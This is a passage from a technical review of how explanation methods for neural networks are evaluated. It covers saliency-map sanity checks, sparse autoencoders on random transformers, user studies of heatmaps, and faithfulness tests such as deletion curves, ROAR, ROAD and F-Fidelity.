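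"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shows how the gradient of a network with random weights can pick out edges. Its example is a single layer that slides one small filter over the image, applies relu and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding relu units are active. In a uniform area they are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, the pattern of active units changes, so the gradient can change too.

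The effect is easy to see in a single row of pixels. Suppose that the filter happens to have the weights 1, 1 and −3, and that part of the row has the values in this table:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

In the uniform parts, the filter's output is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero and the gradient is zero. Only the two units at the edge are active, so the gradient map marks the edge, although nobody trained the filter to find edges.

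Two theoretical papers suggest why guided backpropagation responds so little to the upper layers. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) concludes that the method partly reconstructs the input image, and that this reconstruction is unrelated to the network's decision. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) studies methods that alter the backward pass, which can be written as multiplication by a chain of matrices. It proves that under certain conditions their product approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting signal into a multiple of the same map.

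For example, three multiplications by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turn the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have nothing in common, into (14, 13) and (13, 14). Displayed as heatmaps, the two results would look almost the same. The choice of class and the weights of the top layers affect the starting signal, so their influence on the pattern fades in the same way.

### Does a failed test rule out the method?

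A trained and an untrained network might also produce the same map because it is a reasonable map for both. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map for a trained network highlights it. An untrained network that responds to the only visible object would produce a similar map. ImageNet photographs often have a single, centred object too. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore want researchers to compare the maps over several tasks.

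Researchers designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what an untrained one responds to. In one task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images of digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both were 99% accurate. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. After training, the map highlighted only the espresso, while the map for a network with random weights highlighted both.

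These experiments show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network learned. But the evidence consists of example heatmaps without similarity scores, so it has the usual weakness of qualitative evaluation. Someone with an ordinary photograph of one object also still can't tell a trained network's map from an untrained one's. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that a failed test applies only to a particular combination of method, network and task. Results can also depend on the model in object detection, where *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that explanations of one detector, EfficientDet-D0, passed.

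Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the weight test to rank methods, partly because noise gets an excellent score. They prove that if the covariance between two maps can't be negative, the expected size of their SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for unrelated noise. A method can therefore improve its score by adding noise. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are already noisy, so some of the plain gradient's success may come from noise rather than sensitivity to the weights.

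Binder and colleagues also object that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. In a ResNet, skip connections carry activity past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were strongly correlated, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar.

Even without skip connections, strongly active regions tend to keep their influence. Suppose two groups of neurons, equal in size, feed into another neuron through random weights, and every neuron in the first group is at least five times as active as any in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, then by a known theorem the second group has at most about a 6% chance of contributing more. The same parts of the image are therefore likely to dominate the map before and after randomization.

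Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This test has problems too, because blurred patches make the images unnatural. They conclude that the weight test should be used only to check whether randomization affects an explanation, not how much. Their argument about the top layers is convincing for partly random networks, but it doesn't apply to the bone X-ray example, where every layer was random and the map still looked the same.

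### Revised versions of the weight test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two versions of the model parameter randomization test (MPRT) that address these objections. One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that noise in a method counts less in its favour. It also randomizes the network from the bottom up, so that strong activity in trained lower layers can't carry through.

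The averaging made gradient-based methods look worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore explains only a small part of the difference between the methods.

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps with each other. It measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random:

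score = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the original map, ê is the map for the random network, and ξ is the entropy of a map's histogram, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of attribution values in bin i. If 90% of the original map's values are in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomization spreads the values evenly over the two bins, the entropy rises to 0.69 and the score is 1.13. A higher score counts as better, because a random network should give a less informative explanation.

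This version ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. It also ranked random attributions lower than the original test did, as a good test should. Even so, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one version of LRP sometimes ranked below random attributions. No method was best on every dataset and network. Because a histogram ignores position, swapping the left and right halves of a map would leave its entropy unchanged, so the score would be zero despite an obvious change.

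Hedström and colleagues also scored each test from 0 to 1 on how reliably it behaves when they disturb the images or the network. One of the new versions did best in all 16 comparisons, but the winning scores were only between 0.55 and 0.74, and some of the leads were tiny. The explanations from every method they tested changed at least somewhat when the network became random, so they consider all the methods to pass the yes-or-no test. Whether guided backpropagation passes therefore depends partly on how large a change one requires.

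### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

The same control applies to the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models. Researchers often judge these features with automated interpretability scores. A language model writes a description of a feature based on examples of text that activate it. A model then uses the description to judge whether the words highlighted in new examples activate the feature. A high score means the description predicts the feature's activity well.

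In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. Some versions had their weights from before training, and others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As another control, they gave a trained model random input, so that the same word had a different representation each time it appeared.

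One study scored 100 features from each autoencoder. For the largest language model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with random input scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found something the language model learned.

The features themselves differed between the random and trained models. In the random models, features in every layer tended to respond to a single word, such as "trainers" or "tasks". In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these features still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues measured this range with the entropy of each feature's activity over different words, which rose from layer to layer only in the trained model.

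A random network still passes on information about which word it received, much as a heatmap can reproduce the photograph, so an autoencoder that finds a feature for "trainers" may be describing the random network correctly. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility and do not claim that autoencoders fail on trained models. They also discuss two earlier studies, one on single-layer language models and one on models that play chess, in which trained models did clearly better than random ones. They think the gap narrows in larger language models, and that chess differs because its useful concepts may not be rare, as most words are.

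Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. They fixed either the weights that detect features or the weights that write them back at random values, or let the latter move only a limited distance from their random starting point. The results were close to those of fully trained autoencoders:

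| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activity reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baseline with limited movement is only partly random, because it can turn up to 37 degrees from its starting point while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The main experiments used activity with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A turn of 37 degrees can raise the similarity with a chosen direction to about 0.6, not far below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required for a match. This baseline can therefore learn a good deal, so its high scores are weaker evidence against the measures than those of a fully fixed baseline.

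Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while another type found 3 of the 3,200. The artificial features were random directions that became active independently. This is probably not true of the concepts in a language model, so these recovery rates may not carry over to real models.

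## Literature reviews and user studies: how explanations are judged by eye

Many papers that introduce an explanation method give readers only a few example explanations to judge it by. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, measured how common this is. They searched the titles of papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words like "explain" and "interpret". The search found 606 papers, and 312 of them introduced an explanation method and met the review's other criteria. Of these 312 papers:

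- 33% evaluated their method only with examples
- 58% used a quantitative evaluation
- 22% ran a user study

The shares add up to more than 100% because some papers did both of the last two. Only 23% of the papers with a user study, or about 5% of all 312 papers, recruited experts in the relevant field.

The share of papers that relied on examples alone fell over the period, and the share with a quantitative evaluation rose slightly. The share with a user study stayed at around 20%. But a quantitative evaluation can have the same weakness as judging a heatmap by eye if it measures only plausibility. Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties of a good explanation, and 73 of the papers measured only one, often coherence, their term for plausibility.

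Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, reported a much lower figure for tests with people. They searched Scopus, a large database, for titles and abstracts that mention explainable AI, and found 18,254 papers. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They read those 253 and found that 128 had tested explanations on people, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

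The true share is probably higher, because the search phrases don't include "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment. Abstracts also often don't mention that a user study took place, as Müller (2024) noticed when collecting such studies for *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. Of the 128 studies they counted, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and many asked little more than whether participants found the explanation explainable.

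### What a handful of good examples can show

Suppose that a paper shows heatmaps for five images and all five look right. If the researchers picked the images at random, and the method fails on a share p of all images, the chance of five good maps is (1 − p)⁵. The highest failure rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45

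Five good examples therefore can't rule out a method that fails on 45% of images. The same formula gives the limit for larger samples:

| Random examples, all good | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one of the maps is bad, it takes 93 examples instead of 59 to bring the limit down to 5%.

If researchers choose which example heatmaps to show, the examples show that the method can succeed but put no useful limit on how often it fails. Suppose a method fails on 90% of images. Five images picked at random would all have good maps only once in 100,000 tries. But a researcher who looks through 100 maps has a 98% chance of finding at least five good ones, and a figure made from those five looks just like one from a method that always works. This can happen without any dishonesty, since people tend to illustrate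 a method with its clearest maps.

A figure with one map per image also can't show instability, because it takes two maps to see a change. Even someone who compares pairs of maps can easily miss it. Huang and colleagues estimated that random noise changes the map for a handwritten digit about 1 time in 50. At that rate, someone who compared five random pairs would see no change about 90% of the time.

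### Expectations, colours and the missing answer key

Viewers tend to approve of maps that match what they expect, whereas the calculation assumes that they recognise a bad map. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) found that people agreed with a saliency map more often the better it overlapped with the object. As in the newsgroup example, this preference can lead people to reject a faithful map.

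Saliency maps can also change which image features people consider. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants named the features they thought mattered to a network. When participants saw saliency maps, a significantly larger share of the features they named were ones a map can highlight, such as fur patterns, rather than general attributes of the image. Maps could therefore make people less likely to recognize when a network relies on something that has no single location.

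How a saliency map is drawn also affects how people judge it. In one case from the 2024 study, the same map got six positive responses as a heatmap but only three as a mask that divides the image into important and unimportant parts. The common "jet" colour scale runs from red for the most important regions through green to blue. According to *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), these colours can interfere with those of the image, and unimportant regions can still attract attention.

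Rescaling can both hide differences and create them. Software often divides each map by its own highest score before drawing it. Suppose that three regions of an image have these scores:

| Map | Scores | Scores after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 | 1, 0.50, 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.006, 0.003, 0.0006 | 1, 0.50, 0.10 |
| 3 | 6.00, 0.30, 0.06 | 1, 0.05, 0.01 |

Maps 1 and 2 look identical, although the scores in one are a hundred times larger. In map 3, the second and third regions almost disappear, although their scores are the same as in map 1. Drawing all the maps on one fixed scale would avoid both problems, but it only makes sense for maps from the same method.

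Outlines can mislead the eye even when heatmaps are drawn carefully, as in the junco example. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) compared gradient maps for pictures of clothing from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other only on handwritten digits. The maps looked alike, with an average SSIM of 0.70, but their rank correlation was 0.001, so the two networks ranked the pixels in unrelated ways.

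A viewer who suspects that a map is wrong usually has nothing to check it against, because nobody knows which pixels a large network used. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) avoided this problem by training networks for which the researchers knew roughly which of two concepts mattered more. Fifty online workers then used saliency maps to judge which concept mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

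### Can people find a fault that researchers have planted?

Planting a fault in a model also supplies an answer key. In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 people played the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the breed the model predicted for each, and heatmaps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". The median ratings for three of the models were:

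| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants clearly rejected the model trained with wrong labels. They also rejected one whose top layer had random weights and one that had to classify breeds it had never seen. But they based these decisions mainly on the predicted breeds and seldom on the maps. This was reasonable, because many people can tell a pug from a Saint Bernard without help. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely more on the maps in a task they know nothing about.

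The model that relies on the background is a better test of the maps because it can predict the right breed for the wrong reason. Most participants said its maps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the model. Its median rating was the same as the normal model's when the maps were made with integrated gradients.

The maps probably weren't the main problem. In a related test without participants, the researchers put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images sorted 97% of empty backgrounds into the right class, and its heatmaps highlighted the background. So someone can have a correct map, notice that it looks odd and still not conclude that the model is faulty.

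A warning might help people draw that conclusion. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only some of them that the model might rely on a spurious signal, meaning one with no real connection to the task. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, a list of influential training images, the output of TCAV, or no explanation. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names in advance, such as a particular background. The median ratings, on the same scale from 1 to 5, were:

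| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations are ineffective when people don't know what to look for. This slightly understates SmoothGrad's effect. Without any warning, people who saw its maps rated the faulty model 3, compared with 4 from those who saw no explanation, so the maps do seem to have raised some doubt. But 3 is only the middle of the scale, and a company might still sell a model with that rating.

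The 2022 study also found that heatmaps raise false alarms. The researchers added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children before puberty, and one network learned to recognise this age group by the tag. A normal network made little or no use of it, but its maps often highlighted the tag when an X-ray contained one. The average SSIM between these maps and a map that marks only the tag was between 0.46 and 0.61, depending on the method, compared with 0.65 to 0.81 for the network that relied on the tag. A person who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't be sure that the network uses it.

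Researchers can check for a particular signal without a heatmap, but they have to suspect it first. Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to X-rays that the network had placed in other age groups and counted how often the prediction switched to the age group associated with the tag. They called a network faulty if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10%.

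### Data scientists and surgeons

People who work with models every day also read too much into explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists and other machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company examine a model that predicts income from census data. Some used SHAP charts, and others used a generalized additive model, which is easier to read because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

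The researchers had built six problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the people with high incomes to 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. One of the others wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Only one person noticed that the data had three different names for federal employees.

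On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The 2.5 slightly overstates how much the charts helped, because ten people saw that a model trained on 1994 data might not work well today, which they could have worked out without any chart. Many also missed that some charts had different axis ranges, and so misjudged how much each feature contributed.

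Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The scrambled charts lowered people's confidence in the model but had no significant effect on whether they voiced suspicions or thought the model was ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated it as more ready than not. One person who saw scrambled charts listed education, a private-sector job, marriage and race as signs of a high income and wrote that this "makes actual sense".

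Participants' willingness to use the model is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than it seems. Both models were about 90% accurate on test data, and some participants said they had relied on performance figures like this, so someone who ignored the charts completely could have given the same rating in either group. The invented story about income is stronger evidence, because the person was explaining a ranking that the researchers had scrambled.

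Surgeons seem less impressed by saliency maps. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) surveyed 47 neurosurgeons from 12 countries. Each saw one frame from a video of pituitary surgery, on which coloured outlines marked the anatomical structures that an AI system had recognised. The same frame appeared with five kinds of extra information, and the surgeons rated each from 1 to 5:

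| Extra information | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Map of how certain the system is in each area | 4.18 |
| Certainty score for each structure | 4.08 |
| Score for how similar the scene is to the training images | 3.80 |
| The most similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 |

The surgeons also ranked the five options together with the plain outlines. They didn't rank the saliency map significantly above the outlines alone. One complained that the map shows where the system is looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions".

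The researchers drew the saliency map in a picture editor instead of computing it, so these results are about preferences. Some surgeons objected that the map concentrated on the most obvious structures and neglected the dangerous areas between them, but whoever drew the map chose that emphasis. Khan and colleagues also warn that people may be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood. The survey is therefore a good guide to what surgeons want to know, but it can't show whether a real saliency map would help or mislead them.

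Experiments that measure performance give mixed results. Müller reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, 47 of which included a comparison without maps. The maps helped in 55% of those 47 studies, had no effect in 70% and did harm in 30%. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can find a benefit for some images and harm for others.

The benefits depended on the task. Maps usually helped people judge the AI, for example by predicting its answer, only if the AI was wrong, but they usually helped people classify images themselves only if the AI was right. A doctor who uses an AI system to read scans is classifying images, so the maps may help least when the system makes a mistake. But few of the studies tested this on doctors. At least 62% used laypeople, and fewer than 9% used experts in the field the images came from. Müller also notes that people often like explanations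 that don't improve their performance.

### How to make inspection more reliable

Unlike a score, inspection can reveal a fault nobody thought to measure, such as the classifier's reliance on the word "Posting" in the newsgroup example. Ribeiro and colleagues also used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. One such map doesn't prove much, but it suggests an experiment, such as replacing the snow with grass and checking whether the prediction changes. Kaur and colleagues similarly based their survey on what they had observed in 11 people.

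The choice of examples can also make people better at inspecting explanations. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), people answered questions about a model using LIME or SHAP. Their scores rose significantly after they saw cases the model got wrong, along with changes to the input that would have changed its prediction. A figure that shows only successes leaves out the examples that seem to help people most.

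Researchers who want to draw conclusions from inspection can borrow several precautions from other kinds of experiment:

1. Let a random number generator choose the images before anyone has seen their maps. A sample of 59 is enough to limit the failure rate to 5% if no map fails.
2. Write down in advance what counts as a failure, for example that the brightest spot moves to a different object after slight noise.
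3. Show the maps before and after the change side by side, with the same colour scale.
4. Ask raters who don't know which method or model produced each map.
5. Report all the ratings, including the failures.

Some studies already use blinded ratings or register their analyses in advance. The radiologist who rated the 3D scans for Müller-Franzes and colleagues didn't know which model had produced each map. Kaur and colleagues registered eight outcomes and the comparisons they planned before they analysed the survey.

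Blinded raters can also test whether a heatmap contains visible information about what a network learned. Suppose a rater sees 20 pairs of maps, one from a trained network and one from an untrained network in each pair, and has to pick the trained one. Guessing would give about 10 correct answers, and 15 or more would happen by luck only 2% of the time, so a rater who gets 15 right can probably see a real difference. A score near 10 would suggest that ordinary users couldn't tell the two networks apart either, though 20 pairs are too few to rule out a small difference.

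These precautions work best for questions a person can answer by looking, such as whether a map has moved. They don't help a rater decide whether the network used the highlighted region.

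## Tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model

An explanation that gives every input the same scores is perfectly stable, so faithfulness needs to be measured as well as stability. Randomization tests can show that a map depends on the network's weights, but such a map may still rank the wrong pixels first. Faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model's behaviour, usually by changing the features that the explanation ranks highest and recording how the output changes.

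### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed two of the best-known tests, deletion and insertion, in *RISE* (2018). Deletion starts with the original image and replaces pixels with a neutral value such as grey, in the order of importance given by the explanation. If the model depends on the pixels ranked highest, the class probability drops sharply, so a small area under the probability curve is a good score. Insertion starts with a blank or blurred image and adds the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

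Suppose a model computes f = 3a + 2b + c, the input is (1, 1, 1), and removing a feature sets it to zero:

| Order of removal | Output after each step | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (correct) | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 7 |
| c, b, a (reversed) | 6, 5, 3, 0 | 11 |

The area is the sum of the average heights of the three steps, which is 4.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 7 for the correct order. Inserting the features in the correct order gives outputs of 0, 3, 5 and 6, with an area of 11, while the reverse order gives an area of 7. The correct order scores better on both tests, and for a linear model the two tests always agree.

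They can disagree when one feature can stand in for another. For f = max(a, b) + 0.4c at the same input, the areas are:

| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| a, c, b | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| c, a, b | 2.7 | 2.5 |

The order a, c, b is the best for insertion and the worst for deletion. Once a is present, adding b has no effect, so c is the better second feature to insert. In deletion, the maximum falls only after both a and b are removed, and this order leaves b until last.

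Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur among three common criteria. Sufficiency tests whether the highlighted features alone support the prediction, comprehensiveness tests whether removing them weakens it, and infidelity tests whether the scores predict changes in the output. They argue that the criteria disagree because a list of important features is ambiguous, not because of measurement error. The list could mean that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it.

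A faithfulness test for the letter sent to a rejected loan applicant must first fix which people the applicant is compared with. US rules require the reasons in the letter to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This requirement remains, although the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its 2022 guidance on complex models in 2025. The official interpretation gives two example methods, which compare the applicant either with people who barely passed or with all applicants. These can produce different reasons for an applicant who earns $40,000 and has two late payments. If people who barely passed average $41,000 and no late payments, the late payments stand out, but if all applicants average $70,000 and two late payments, income stands out.

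For images, deletion mostly tests the model on images close to the original, while insertion tests it on images close to a blank one. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps tend to do better at deletion and spread-out maps at insertion. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) treats insertion as the less relevant test. In its insertion results for 2,000 ImageNet photographs, gradient times input and occlusion each scored below a random map in three of four comparisons. Either the explanations or the test could be poor, and these results alone don't show which.

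The main weakness of the deletion and insertion tests is that a photograph with half its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the model's training data. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) warn in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* that the output can then change enormously even if the removed pixels had little relevance. *DECAF* (You, 2026) studied pairs of images that show the same object on different backgrounds, and gradually revealed both. Changing only how the images were revealed raised the total difference in the model's responses by nearly 80%, but the part that agreed with the difference between the complete images barely changed. Instead, the response grew more than fourfold for pairs that the model treated almost identically once they were complete. A deletion or insertion curve can include many such reactions to incomplete images.

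### ROAR: remove pixels and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the drop in accuracy occurs because the altered images are unlike those the network was trained on. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%, so they still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects.

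Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore trains a new network before measuring accuracy:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top t% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Lower accuracy is supposed to mean a better explanation. The new network was trained on images with greyed-out pixels, so their presence alone no longer lowers its accuracy.

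The results were presented at a conference in 2019. Three popular methods, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, did worse than a random ranking on three photograph collections, whether ROAR removed 10% or 90% of the pixels. They also did no better than an edge detector. Two relatives of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

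ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 networks. Some of these were for a companion test that keeps the pixels ranked most important and removes the rest. The methods scored about the same on that test.

A more basic objection is that the retrained network is a different model. The lender's table lists income twice, in dollars and in thousands of dollars. If the original model uses only the dollar column, a faithful attribution gives that column all the credit. When ROAR removes the dollar column, the new model learns to use the other one and accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide an effect, and measure accuracy at several levels of removal to find the point where the last copy is removed.

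An explanation can also get a good score without reflecting the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) give an example with two features. The label always equals the first feature, and the second is an unrelated coin flip. An explanation that always ranks the first feature highest gets a perfect ROAR score, even for a model that uses the second. This happens because ROAR measures how much the removed features reveal about the label, not how much the model used them.

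The same problem affects the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining. It has 16 features, only four of which contain the signal. When they removed the other twelve first, the original linear model quickly lost accuracy, but retrained models lost none until they began removing the informative features. They concluded that the early drop was misleading. But most of the noise comes from a single random number that all the features share, so the original model can use the twelve signal-free features to cancel noise in the other four. The early drop therefore largely reflects the original model's real dependence on those twelve features.

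In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Tan also raises the concern about fidelity to the original model and proposes a test that doesn't require retraining. The test hides random parts of an image thousands of times and checks whether the parts that most affect the prediction also most affect the explanation. It doesn't work for every faithful explanation. For example, the gradient of a linear model is exactly right, but it is the same for every input, so hiding parts of the image doesn't change it.

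### ROAD and F-Fidelity

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the answer. Suppose a network is trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation marks the object, and removing it leaves a grey patch on the same side. A retrained network can infer the answer from the patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that this leak is large. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which record the positions of the removed pixels but none of the picture itself. With masks from one explanation method, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for complete images.

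Their alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the removed pixels hard to spot. It fills each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and a little noise:

new value = (1/6) · (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) · (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) + noise

If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones are all 0.3, the new value is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 before noise is added. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

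Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a fixed filling colour and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling used in their test, ROAD, it was 0.61. Retraining made little difference to the rankings with this filling, so ROAD leaves it out. Evaluating one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR, which retrains the model, on the same hardware. The higher correlation shows that the ranking depends less on the removal order, but both orders can still produce the same wrong ranking.

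Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, retrain only once, and without using any explanation. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share β, so that missing features become familiar but their positions reveal nothing about the class. The test then compares accuracy before and after removing a random part of the s most important features:

FFid⁺ = accuracy on complete inputs − accuracy after removing part of the top s features

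A second score, FFid⁻, does the same with the remaining features. A good explanation has a high FFid⁺ and a low FFid⁻. The test never removes more features than the fine-tuning did. For an input with n features, the share it removes from the top s is

min(α, βn/s)

where α is the share the user asked for. With 10,000 pixels, β = 0.1, s = 5,000 and α = 0.5, the user has asked to remove 2,500 pixels, but the limit reduces this to 1,000.

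To check the test itself, Zheng and colleagues took an explanation and replaced more and more of it with noise. The version with the least noise should rank first. The table shows how well three tests recovered this order on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, when they removed the important pixels. It is easier to read with the signs flipped, so here 1 means the correct order and −1 the reverse:

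| Explanation | Plain removal | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps in almost exactly the wrong order, giving noisier maps better scores. F-Fidelity did much better but was not perfect. On a second image dataset, it recovered the order completely for both methods. For short film reviews, plain removal already recovered the order completely, so F-Fidelity's extra work brought no benefit.

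This check is fairly easy because it compares a map only with noisier versions of itself. A user choosing between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients has a harder problem. The fine-tuned copy is also not the original model, though it is probably closer to it than a network trained from scratch is.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids that objection for text by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa with masked words before anyone uses it, so the test runs on the same model that makes the predictions. The fine-tuning didn't reduce performance on any of 16 datasets. Only developers who can still change their model can use this method, so it doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished one.

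### Infidelity: predicting changes in the output

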